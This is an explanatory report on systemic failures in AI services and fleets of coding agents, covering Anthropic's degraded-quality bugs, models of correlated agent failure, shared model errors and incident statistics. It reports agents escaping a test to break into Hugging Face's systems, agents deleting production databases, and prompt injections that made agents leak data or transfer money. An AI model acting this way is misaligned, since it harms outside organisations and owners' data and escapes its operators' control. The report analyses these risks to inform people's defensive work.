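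### When a model service gives worse answers

In an outage, the service returns an error or nothing at all. A model service can also keep answering while the quality of its answers falls. This happened at Anthropic between August and early September 2025, when three separate bugs affected its Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

- From 5 August, the service sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones, and the answers got worse. This affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first. A routine change to the way Anthropic spread traffic over its servers then made the problem much worse, and at the peak, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests in one hour.
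- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made models choose words that did not fit. An answer in English might contain a Thai word, and code might contain obvious errors.
- Also from late August, a change to the way the models pick each word exposed an older bug in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip. The system sometimes discarded the most likely next word. An earlier workaround had been hiding the bug, and Anthropic's engineers had removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

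The routing bug directly affected coding agents. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code while the bug was active had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The service tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people received poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual.

Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were largely unaffected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the second and third bugs affected neither platform. Clouds can offer the same model without sharing all the faults of the software that runs it.

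Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic's status page entry *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had identified the causes and deployed measures against each. Automated alerts at Cloudflare and OpenAI had flagged their faults within minutes.

### Why degraded answers are hard to notice

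A failing server usually returns an error code, which software can count, but a bad answer from an AI model looks like any other answer. To detect a bad answer, someone has to read it and know what a good one would have been.

Models also give some bad answers when everything works, so engineers have to find an increase in errors that were already there. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a model normally fails 5% of test tasks, and that every affected request fails. If a bug affects 0.8% of requests, the failure rate rises from 5% to about 5.8%:

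0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 100% ≈ 5.8%

Engineers would need to run about 14,000 tasks before the bug appears and another 14,000 after to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small rise with a standard statistical test. If the bug affects 16% of requests, the failure rate rises to about 20%, and around 70 tasks before and 70 after are enough. Real bugs are harder to detect than this because not every affected request fails. Anthropic says its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

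Anthropic's bugs were also hard to diagnose because its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, the three bugs overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different platforms. The compiler bug could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic released changes to a small group first, which Cloudflare and CrowdStrike had failed to do with their files, but a staged rollout only helps if someone can detect a fault in the first stage.

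Similar problems returned in spring 2026, this time in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

| Change | Purpose | Effect | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model thinks | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user resumes an idle session | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug deleted it again at every later turn | 26 March to 10 April |
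| An instruction to write less | Shorter answers | A 3% drop in one test | 16 to 20 April |

The second change is the most worrying for operational damage because it removed Claude Code's earlier reasoning, which recorded why it chose each step. Claude Code kept running commands and editing files, but increasingly without remembering why. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Al Hasan and Biswas found agents losing track of a system's state under these conditions, although Anthropic does not report that the bug led to any deleted data or crashed systems.

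Human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff had all failed to catch the faulty change. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug during testing, and engineers needed more than a week to find it. The API was not affected, so companies that had built other agents on the same models avoided all three problems unless they used Anthropic's toolkit for building agents.

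Bad answers can also outlast the fault that caused them. After a model service outage, customers can usually carry on from where they stopped. But if an agent wrote flawed code during a month of degraded quality, the flaws remain in the customer's software after the provider has fixed its servers, and the provider cannot remove them.

### One gateway, many systems

In 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets a program use many providers' models through one interface. This was an attack, not an AI error, but it shows how widely a problem in a gateway can spread. A gateway typically holds the secret keys for every provider behind it, and all the prompts and answers pass through it. Other AI tools include LiteLLM as a component, so an organisation can depend on it without having chosen it.

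### Which failures were systemic

| Failure | What started it | Shared layer | Speed of spread | Reach | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A content file that required a missing input | Security software on customers' computers | 78 minutes | 8.5 million Windows devices | By hand; about 99% after ten days |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | New telemetry | Control planes of the model service | 29 minutes | All OpenAI services | 4 hours 22 minutes |
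| Anthropic, August–September 2025 | Three infrastructure bugs | Servers and software that run the models | Gradual, then a sharp rise after a routine change | Up to 16% of one model's requests | Weeks |
| AWS, October 2025 | A race condition in DNS automation | A regional database service | Immediate, followed by a cascade | Many AWS services and their customers | About 14.5 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A permission change that produced an oversized file | A network between websites and visitors | Minutes | Most of the network's core traffic | About 3 hours for most traffic, 6 for everything |
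| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Two product decisions and a bug | The harness of a coding agent | With each release | Users of Claude Code and two related products | 4 to 34 days for each change |

The CrowdStrike, AWS and Cloudflare failures were systemic because one fault at each company stopped work at many others. CrowdStrike's was almost purely a common-cause failure, in which millions of machines crashed because each had loaded the same file. The AWS outage was mainly a cascade, in which failure spread from one service to others that relied on it. Cloudflare's outage combined the two, since the same file crashed its machines everywhere and services that relied on those machines then failed too.

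OpenAI's outage of December 2024 was also systemic because many businesses used its API, and so were the larger outages of 2026. The harm was probably smaller. Most customers lost some hours of work, and those that used AI only to draft text could wait or do the job another way. The harm will grow if more companies connect models to tasks that cannot be delayed.

The two periods of degraded quality at Anthropic are harder to classify. The faults were systemic in reach, because each one affected many organisations through a shared service. But nobody has measured how much the worse answers harmed those organisations, so it is unclear whether the harm was serious.

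None of these failures is known to have begun with an AI's mistake. The post-mortems describe a forgotten assumption in a database query, an unlucky sequence of events in an automated process, a number that did not match between two parts of a program, and settings or product changes whose effects engineers did not foresee. Cloudflare's and Anthropic's failures involved AI systems, but the errors were in the software around the models.

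Companies usually explain what a faulty change did but rarely say who or what wrote it. For example, Anthropic does not say whether a person or a coding agent wrote the change that deleted Claude Code's reasoning. It does report that Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find the bug when engineers later asked it to review the change, while the newer Opus 4.7 found it once it had access to all the relevant code. Several of OpenAI's outages in 2026 have no published cause, so an AI mistake could have caused one of them.

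An agent's mistake would spread by the same routes as these faults. If a coding agent had written Cloudflare's query and made the same assumption that only one database was visible, the same file would have reached the same machines. The Kiro outage at Amazon stayed small by comparison because the agent deleted one service's resources and did not change anything that AWS automatically sends to all its customers.

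## When many agents fail together

If a company runs a thousand coding agents that make mistakes independently, the mistakes average out, because when one agent breaks something, the other 999 carry on. The mistakes don't average out if something makes all the agents worse on the same day (a common-cause failure), or if one agent's failure sets off failures in others (a cascade).

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model both possibilities with mathematics that economists developed for banking crises. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They ask how much harm a fleet of agents would suffer if conditions turned bad, rather than trying to predict which agent will fail.

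### A shock that hits every agent

In the model, the harm that one agent does in one episode, meaning one limited piece of work, has two parts:

L = M × B + ξ

- L is the agent's total harm.
- B is 1 if a shared shock occurs and 0 if it does not. It has the same value for every agent. The chance of a shock is p.
- M is the extra harm that the shock causes per agent.
- ξ (xi) is the harm from the agent's own separate mistakes. It differs from agent to agent, and its average is μ (mu).

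Nagaraj and Lee measure danger by expected shortfall, which is the average of the worst cases. The level τ (tau) sets how bad a case must be to count. At τ = 0.95, expected shortfall is the average over the worst 5% of episodes. They prove that as a fleet grows, the expected shortfall of its average harm per agent tends to

M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

as long as p is no larger than 1 − τ. The number of agents does not appear in the formula.

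Suppose that a shock does 100 units of harm to each agent (M = 100) and occurs in 1% of episodes (p = 0.01), that separate mistakes do 1 unit of harm per agent on average (μ = 1), and that τ = 0.95. The expected loss, which is the average over all episodes, is 100 × 0.01 + 1 = 2 units per agent. The expected shortfall, which is the average over the worst 5% of episodes, is 100 × 0.01 / 0.05 + 1 = 21 units per agent. It is higher because shocks occur in a fifth of those worst episodes. The loss per agent is 101 units in the episodes with a shock and about 1 unit in the rest.

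Suppose instead that each agent has its own independent 1% chance of the same 100-unit failure. The expected loss is still 2. But in a fleet of 10,000, about 100 agents fail in any episode, and that number varies little. In the worst 5% of episodes, the loss is only about 2.2 units per agent, and a larger fleet would bring the figure closer to 2. Adding agents therefore removes nearly all the risk from separate failures, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the shared one.

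Nagaraj and Lee checked their formula by simulating fleets of up to 2,048 agents. With their own numbers, the formula gave 0.75 and the simulation gave 0.752, against an expected loss of 0.18. This confirms the algebra but can't show that real agents behave like the simulated ones.

They advise limiting how many agents depend on any single foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many products are built. The advice is sound, but expected shortfall at the 95% level may not show the benefit. Suppose the fleet in the example is split evenly among five models, each with its own independent 1% chance of a shock. One shock now hits only a fifth of the agents, so the average loss across the fleet is 20 units per agent instead of 100. But shocks are about five times as frequent, and because they all still fall within the worst 5% of episodes, the expected shortfall stays at 21. At τ = 0.99,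 which covers only the worst 1% of episodes, the split reduces it from 101 to about 23. An organisation that could survive a loss of 20 but not one of 100 should use the figures at τ = 0.99.

Ordinary software already produces shocks of this kind, as Cloudflare's oversized file did when it reached every machine in the network.

### A failure that passes from agent to agent

The second part of the model starts with a failure in one agent. Two agents are linked if they share something that could carry the failure, such as a code repository or a set of credentials. Each agent has c links on average, and q is the chance that a failure crosses any one link. A failing agent therefore passes the failure to an average of β = c × q other agents, where β is the branching ratio.

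How far a failure spreads depends on whether β is above or below 1. If each agent has ten links and q is 0.08, β is 0.8. The first failure leads to 0.8 more on average, those lead to another 0.64, and so on, for an average total of five failed agents, including the first. That average is about the same in a fleet of a thousand agents as in a fleet of a million.

If q is 0.15, β is 1.5 and the failure can keep growing. The share of the fleet that a large outbreak reaches, S, is the positive solution of

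S = 1 − e^(−β × S)

An agent escapes only if no failure crosses any of its links. When a share S of the fleet has failed, β × S failures reach an agent on average, and the chance that none does is e^(−β × S). At the end of a large outbreak, this chance equals the share of agents that escaped, 1 − S. For β = 1.5, S is about 0.58, so a large outbreak reaches about 58% of the fleet. In this model, the chance that a first failure becomes a large outbreak is also about 58%, and otherwise it dies out after a few agents.

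Dividing the fleet into ten equal segments with no links between them limits the outbreak to 58% of one segment, or 5.8% of the fleet.

| Chance of crossing a link (q), with ten links per agent | Branching ratio (β) | Reach of a large outbreak, undivided fleet | Reach with ten segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.8 | No large outbreak | No large outbreak |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 18% | 1.8% |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 58% | 5.8% |
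| 0.20 | 2.0 | 80% | 8.0% |

The figures for segments can overstate the spread of a failure because they assume that each agent still has ten links, all inside its own segment. If a company cut the links between segments without replacing them, each agent would keep about one link, β would fall to 0.15, and no large outbreak could happen. But the figures understate the spread when a failure starts in several segments, because the limit applies to each starting point. A failure that starts in all ten segments at once can still reach 58% of the fleet. An attacker might cause this, and a bad model update would do so automatically.

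Failure can spread by a second route when agents read each other's messages, because one agent can persuade another to use its valid permissions for a harmful action. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, shared technical systems give a branching ratio of 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, for a total of 1.2. A large outbreak then reaches 31% of the fleet, although a company that checked only the technical links would have judged the fleet safe. The two ratios add up only if a persuaded agent can spread the failure by both routes. If it can spread the failure only by persuasion, the larger ratio determines whether a large outbreak is possible, and in this fleet that ratio is 0.8, below the threshold of 1.

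Agents can also copy each other's behaviour even when none of them is compromised. If each agent passes on half of its peers' average harm, the fleet's harm doubles, from 21 units in the earlier example to 42. Nagaraj and Lee show that even agents built on entirely different models can fail together this way if they rely on each other more under stress. They describe this increased reliance as a conjecture. The evidence they cite on ordinary conditions is fairly reassuring. In a trading experiment by Hansen and Lee, language models followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for human professionals. But when the experimenters explicitly instructed the models to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, so an operator's instructions can change the result.

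### Damage that nobody can undo

For irreversible actions, the expected shortfall of a large fleet settles at

F = θ × φ₀ + θ × g × (φ − φ₀) × (1 − v) × p / (1 − τ)

- F is the floor, the level of harm that remains however large the fleet becomes.
- θ (theta) is the harm from one irreversible action.
- φ₀ (phi zero) is the chance that an agent takes the action in ordinary conditions, and φ is the chance that an exposed agent takes it during a shared shock.
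- g is the share of the fleet that is exposed to the shock.
- v is the strength of prevention, from 0 (none) to 1 (the shock adds no danger).
- p and τ have the same meaning as before.

Nagaraj and Lee use θ = 1, φ₀ = 0.01, φ = 0.5, p = 0.03 and τ = 0.95. If every agent is exposed and there is no prevention, the floor is 0.304. Exposing only half the agents lowers it to 0.157. Prevention of strength 0.5 with every agent exposed has the same effect, because the formula multiplies the exposed share, g, by 1 − v, where v is the strength of prevention. Better monitoring does not change the floor, because in this part of the model a monitor detects the action only after it has happened, and the formula has no term for detection.

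The paper applies the model to a code-automation fleet. Its agents can read, change, merge and deploy code, and they all use the same foundation model and release tools. The shared shock is either a poisoned package (a software component that someone has put harmful code in) or a model update that worsens every agent's judgement. The irreversible actions are deleting a production database, overwriting a project's recorded history, and replacing credentials so that nobody can recover them.

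In such a fleet, a bad model update does as much damage per agent with a thousand agents as with a hundred. Rolling out the update in stages lowers g, which lowers the floor. A poisoned package spreads further if one compromised agent can reach others through shared credentials. Removing the agents' permission to delete a database prevents them from destroying it, which reviewing their work afterwards cannot do.

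Nagaraj and Lee give no numbers for this example. The line between reversible and irreversible is also less fixed than their list suggests. PocketOS's deleted data looked permanently lost until Railway restored it. If a good copy exists elsewhere, deleting a database causes an outage rather than a permanent loss, so this formula doesn't cover it.

### How well the assumptions hold

Nagaraj and Lee state that their numbers are illustrative and are not claims about real systems. The hardest number to estimate is p, since a company may have seen one fleet-wide failure or none. Suppose it has run 300 episodes without a shock. That record is compatible with p = 0.01, which would still produce 300 shock-free episodes in a row about 5% of the time, and also with p = 0.0001. In the worked example, the expected shortfall is 21 if p = 0.01 and 1.2 if p = 0.0001, so the company can't tell from this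 record whether its fleet is dangerous or fairly safe.

The chance of crossing a link, q, is just as uncertain, and small errors in estimating it matter a great deal near the threshold. In the table, raising q from 0.08 to 0.11 turns a chain of about five failures into an outbreak that can reach 18% of the fleet. The value of q also depends on what is spreading. The model describes a compromise, such as a stolen credential that opens the next system. An honest mistake usually doesn't spread this way. The PocketOS agent's deletion, for example, could not make any other agent delete anything. A mistake crosses a link only when another agent relies on the result, such as by reading a false note or installing a faulty library. So q is probably much lower for mistakes than for attacks, though the paper has no measurements of either.

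The model also draws the links at random, while real fleets have hubs, such as a gateway or a code repository that hundreds of agents use. Nagaraj and Lee expect most networks to have a threshold, but not necessarily at the same point. Concentrating links on a few hubs raises the branching ratio. If agents that share tools also exchange messages with each other, the two kinds of link overlap, which lowers the ratio.

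The assumption about detection is the easiest to challenge. A permission prompt that holds a command until somebody answers can prevent an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee accept this in their chapter on single agents, where they say that review can partly replace prevention if it can block an action. A reviewer who stopped nine out of ten destructive commands would leave roughly a tenth of the danger. Nagaraj and Lee call their result a claim about how a system's controls are arranged, which has to be defended for each system. Their result fits an agent that runs with its prompts switched off better than one that has to wait for approval.

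Review by another AI model might fail at the worst moment, however, if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models give the same wrong answer. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other Stanford University's Helm. It also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions.

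For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The paper's abstract mentions "over 350" models near the 60% agreement figure, but that figure comes from the smaller set, Helm. Agreement is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, which leaves more wrong answers to choose from. Relative to chance, agreement is higher on Hugging Face, at more than three times the random rate, compared with just under twice for Helm.

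Using models from different companies offers only limited protection against shared mistakes. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more, with agreement about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In the Hugging Face data, company and shared architecture had larger effects, of about 7 and 8 points. Businesses tend to buy the best models, which make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes those models do make are more alike.

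These shared errors weaken review by AI. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same error. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, sometimes especially those from the same company. A model that checks an agent's commands could likewise miss mistakes it would have made itself, although checking commands is a different task from grading quiz answers.

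In a simulation based on the CV ratings, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75^20). This comparison exaggerates the problem because some applicants fit the job badly and sensible firms would all reject them. The simulation still shows how separate firms can all make the same decision about one person.

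Models can agree on a wrong answer without sharing a flaw. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, including to people, so models can easily agree more often than random guessing would predict. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had apparently failed. All 37 chose the same option on one question, and 36 did on each of six others. The study found that some of this agreement came from flaws in the test.

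### From wrong answers to destructive actions

The quiz results make it plausible that agents built on different models would misread the same situation, but they don't yet show that those agents would cause the same damage. Each quiz question has only three or nine wrong answers, while an agent with a wrong belief can act on it in many ways. Given the same credential mismatch, one agent might delete a volume, another might create a duplicate, and a third might stop and ask. The damage also depends on what each agent has permission to do, which differs from company to company.

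Timing matters even more, because coding agents meet dangerous situations at different moments in different projects, whereas all the models in a quiz answer the same question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 agents each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of deleting a database. They would delete one every ten days on average, and the owners would have little reason to connect their losses. If a bad update made deletion a hundred times as likely for one day, the agents would delete about ten databases that day. That would be a common-cause failure, but about 9,990 of the agents' users would still lose no database. By contrast, when Nagaraj and Lee set φ at 0.5, they assume that half of the exposed agents take the irreversible action during a shock.

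So far, destructive errors and simultaneous failures have occurred separately. Users' complaints describe similar errors at different times. The faulty changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 affected many users at once, but as far as Anthropic reported, they deleted no data.

To test whether agents built on different models make the same destructive mistakes, researchers could place two such agents in the same 1,000 sandboxed situations, each with a tempting destructive command. If each agent took the destructive step in 20 situations and their errors were independent, both would do so in the same situation an average of 0.4 times (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.02). If both did so in 15 of the same situations, spreading work across the two models would offer little protection against a trigger that many companies met at once.

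### Agents in simulated markets

Real cases of many agents failing together are scarce, so researchers work with scenarios and simulations. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) say research on the subject is just beginning, and identify risks by building scenarios, such as a power grid in which AI agents trade energy. Financial markets are easier to study because researchers can set an asset's true value in a simulation and measure how far the price strays from it.

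In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They split each model's trades into a part that responded to the gap between price and true value, and a remainder. The remainders were correlated between models, and more strongly for more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation. Seven models give only 21 pairs to compare, so the trend is less certain than it would be with a larger sample.

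If ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the remainders, σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of one model's remainder, and N is the number of models, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

As in the model of the shared shock, adding models shrinks the first term, which comes from their separate errors, towards zero but leaves the second, which comes from the errors they share, unchanged. For these models the second term was 0.010 and the variance of a single model was 0.021. Pooling similar models, however many, would therefore remove at most about half of the variance.

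The same similarity between models improved pricing in one simulated market and worsened it in another. Ross and colleagues ran markets in which language models traded alongside random traders, and they changed the asset's true value twice. When the models had accurate information, the price was closer to the true value if models made up a larger share of the traders. In another version, every model received comments in every round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, and was instructed to trade on a lower estimate. When models did all the trading in this version, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline.

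The second result is close to an attack, because the comments told the models what to do. The test was also severe, because every trader in a given market used the same model and read the same false comments. The nearest equivalent for coding agents is a false document that many of them consult. Amazon reported that one engineer made a mistake after an AI tool drew bad advice from an outdated wiki page, but hundreds of agents could read such a page in a day. Ross and colleagues leave open whether their results apply outside finance.

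Agents can also do collective damage without false information. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) describes simulations in which fifteen agents had money in a bank that could survive if enough of them left it there. No agent was told to cause trouble, yet the bank failed in 77% of the runs. Each withdrawal protected the agent that made it and weakened the bank for the rest. When depositors could form binding coalitions, the failure rate fell to 26%. These figures are weak evidence about real banks, because the researchers chose conditions in which the bank could either survive or collapse, and ran each of the seven models only five times per setting. The mechanism is still relevant to software. Retried requests prolonged OpenAI's outage of 20 April 2026, although each retry was sensible on its own.

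### Why financial regulators worry about concentration

Financial regulators have begun to treat shared AI suppliers as a possible source of systemic failure. European Central Bank research published in November 2026 found that relying on a few AI providers could expose banks and asset managers to the same risks even when they use the technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. For example, a bank's fraud detector and another firm's investment tool may fail at the same time if both depend on the same provider.

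The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that could cross borders, is worried mainly about attacks. In August 2026, its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, warned finance ministers about the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his concern that AI could change the speed and scale of cyber risk, especially because of "highly concentrated third-party service providers". According to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, he also asked firms to prepare for disruption that hits several of them, or a technology they share, at the same time.

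The FSB addresses mistakes more clearly in a later report on good practice. It warns that highly autonomous agents may act outside their intended limits, which could lead to "unauthorized or erroneous actions" and disrupt connected systems, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The FSB also withdrew earlier guidance that told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and now stresses that agents do not reason like people.

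These warnings are good evidence that many firms depend on the same suppliers. They are weaker evidence about AI mistakes, because that dependence makes any fault at a supplier more harmful, whether it comes from a model, a person, an ordinary bug or an attacker.

### The Hugging Face incident

Bailey's letter followed several tests in which AI agents acted against outside organisations without authorisation. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that some 700 of about 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

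The incident shows that large numbers of agents can cross from one organisation's systems into another's. In the deleted-database cases, the agents damaged only their owners' systems, but here one company's test harmed another company that had no part in it.

The agents in this incident had been set to practise attacks in a test, and they carried out a real one on a target outside it. Unlike in a typical attack, no person chose the victim, though people contributed by running the test with barriers that failed. The PocketOS deletion, by contrast, was a simple mistake during routine work. This incident therefore provides little evidence of how often coding agents make damaging errors in ordinary use.

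It is also unclear why so many agents acted together. They shared a task and a test environment, which would be a common cause, but they also communicated, so some may have drawn in others. Nagaraj and Lee warn that these two mechanisms can produce the same totals. The share that took part, 58%, matches the large outbreak in the worked example only by coincidence, because the example's numbers are invented. The order of events would be more informative than the totals. If agents usually joined only after reading messages from others, the failure probably spread between them, but if many began independently, the shared task or model is the more likely explanation.

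## How often AI-assisted changes cause incidents

The deletion at PocketOS and the Kiro outage at Amazon show that an agent's mistake can stop a service, but not how often this happens. Calculating a rate requires both the number of failed actions and the total number of actions, and nobody counts all the actions that coding agents take on private computers and company servers.

The number of failures is uncertain too. Losing a database in nine seconds makes headlines, but most people never hear about a faulty setting that an engineer fixes within hours. Companies rarely publish the causes of their outages, and even Amazon's internal note about a "trend of incidents" did not specify which incidents it meant. The 547 failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed are no better as a guide, since they came from users who had complaints.

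The number of published incidents can therefore rise while the risk per task falls. If published incidents double in a year in which agents do three times as much work, the risk per task has fallen by a third.

### What the incident collections count

The AI Incident Database lists events that others have already reported. It groups a new case under an older one as a "variant" if both have the same causes, harms and AI system, so ten similar deletions by one agent can count as a single incident. It also counts disputed cases the same as confirmed ones. Its entry on the Kiro outage cites five reports, including Amazon's denial, and says that Kiro "reportedly" deleted part of the environment. The entry dates from April 2026, nearly four months after the event.

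The OECD's monitor uses software to collect and classify news stories automatically. A story counts as an incident if an AI system has already caused harm, and as a hazard if the harm is only possible. The entries differ greatly in size. For example, OECD's *AI-Generated Code Increases Engineer Workload and Software Defects in Japan* (2026) counts as one incident but covers a survey of 322 engineers, 78.6% of whom (about 250 people) had experienced bugs caused by AI-generated code.

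OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* covers a single production failure at a start-up, which then fired the developer responsible, and this also counts as one incident. The entry's AI-generated explanation calls the start-up's production system "critical infrastructure", a term people normally use for power grids and hospitals. Collections like these are good for finding cases, but their totals combine events that have little in common.

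### The CASE study of 62 agent failures

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) screened 363 candidate cases from public sources and kept 62 failures of AI agents. Of these, 35 came from the AI Incident Database, 26 from company post-mortems and researchers' disclosures, and one from a risk repository at MIT. They kept a case only if the system planned and used tools over several steps and the account explained how the failure happened. The set includes all kinds of agents, not only those that write code.

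Each failure has one primary cause, which belongs to one of four layers, and may have secondary causes in other layers:

| Layer | What failed | Primary cause | Primary or secondary cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The limits and checks on a single agent | 52 (84%) | 85% |
| Adaptive systems | The interaction between agents | 7 (11%) | 27% |
| Supervisory | Human oversight | 2 (3%) | 69% |
| Engineering operations | Deployment, monitoring or rollback | 1 (2%) | 79% |

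The 84% figure results largely from how the study classified failures. When several layers failed, it counted the earliest layer that could have stopped the failure as the primary cause, and tighter limits on the agent could have stopped almost all of the failures. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on the finding that 82% of the failures involved more than one layer.

That finding depends on the secondary causes, which are the least reliable part of the data. To classify the causes, the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 read each case twice, with differently worded prompts, and fixed rules turned its answers into layers. The two passes agreed well on primary causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. When GPT-5.6, a model from another company, repeated the work, kappa fell to 0.643. The first author settled the disagreements, which raised the number of failures in the set from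 50 to 62. Of all the secondary layers that either model assigned to a failure, both assigned only about one in six on average (an overlap of 0.173).

Many of the failures were caused by attacks. The most common mechanisms in the control layer include hidden instructions that made an agent leak data or transfer money, and prompts that got a model to ignore its rules. The layers don't separate attacks from mistakes, so the 84% doesn't measure how often agents fail without being attacked.

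Such a count is a poor measure of risk, as the dates of the failures show. The set contains 14 failures from 2023 and 2024 combined, 37 from 2025, and 11 from January to July 2026. The monthly average fell by about half, from 3.1 in 2025 to 1.6 in 2026, although Telukunta and colleagues describe the record as accelerating. The drop is more likely due to late reporting than to agents becoming half as dangerous while more people were using them. The Kiro outage, for example, took months to reach the database.

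### A company that doubled its output

A better measure starts from all the changes a company makes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed a mid-sized software company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged into the company's code.

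The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after AI adoption with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase.

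The extra changes did not obviously lower quality. The share of pull requests the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that reverted, or undid, an earlier change declined slightly.

Over the same period, the company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. Either automated review made up for the reduced human review, or the faults that got through did not lead to reverts.

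### The failure rate and the number of failures

A company that makes more changes can have more incidents even if each change is as safe as before. If 5% of changes fail, 100 changes produce 5 failures and 209 changes produce about 10. To keep failures at 5 with 209 changes, the company would have to cut its failure rate to 2.4%.

Reverts at the company He and colleagues studied followed this pattern. They estimate that the average developer's output of pull requests rose by 80% and the number of reverts rose by 40%. Reverts per pull request therefore fell by about a fifth, but engineers still had more reverts to deal with.

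The failure rate per change shows whether AI-assisted changes are more dangerous than others. The total number of failures matters more to customers and to the engineers who answer the alarms. If a company released twice as much code at the same failure rate, the alarms would roughly double, and a manager might wrongly conclude that AI writes bad code.

### Why reverts miss operational damage

Reverts are easy to count in the code's history, but counting them misses many incidents because engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. Without records from the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. They found that after merging an AI-written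 change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature. This finding doesn't establish which code the fixes repaired, so it is only mildly reassuring.

Some of the worst damage never passes through a pull request. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with a direct command to Railway, so a count of merged and reverted changes would have missed it. Undoing a code change also doesn't bring back deleted data. Some reverts, meanwhile, involve no damage, such as when a company postpones a feature launch.

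Growth in the number of merged changes also makes the revert share look smaller than it is. Suppose a company merges 100 changes in March and 120 in April, and in April it reverts 5 of the March changes. Dividing the 5 reverts by April's total gives 4.2%, although the company reverted 5% of the March changes. He and colleagues recognise that some incidents don't lead to reverts and that growth lowers the share, and they conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

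### DORA and Faros AI

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, uses measures that are closer to operational damage. Its change failure rate is the share of deployments that fail, and its rework rate is the share that are unplanned repairs of a problem in production, according to RedMonk (2025). In DORA's 2025 research, teams that used more AI had less stable software delivery, which Google Cloud (2025) attributes to a larger volume of changes exposing weak testing and slow feedback. This is a correlation based mainly on surveys, and the teams that used more AI may have differed in other ways.

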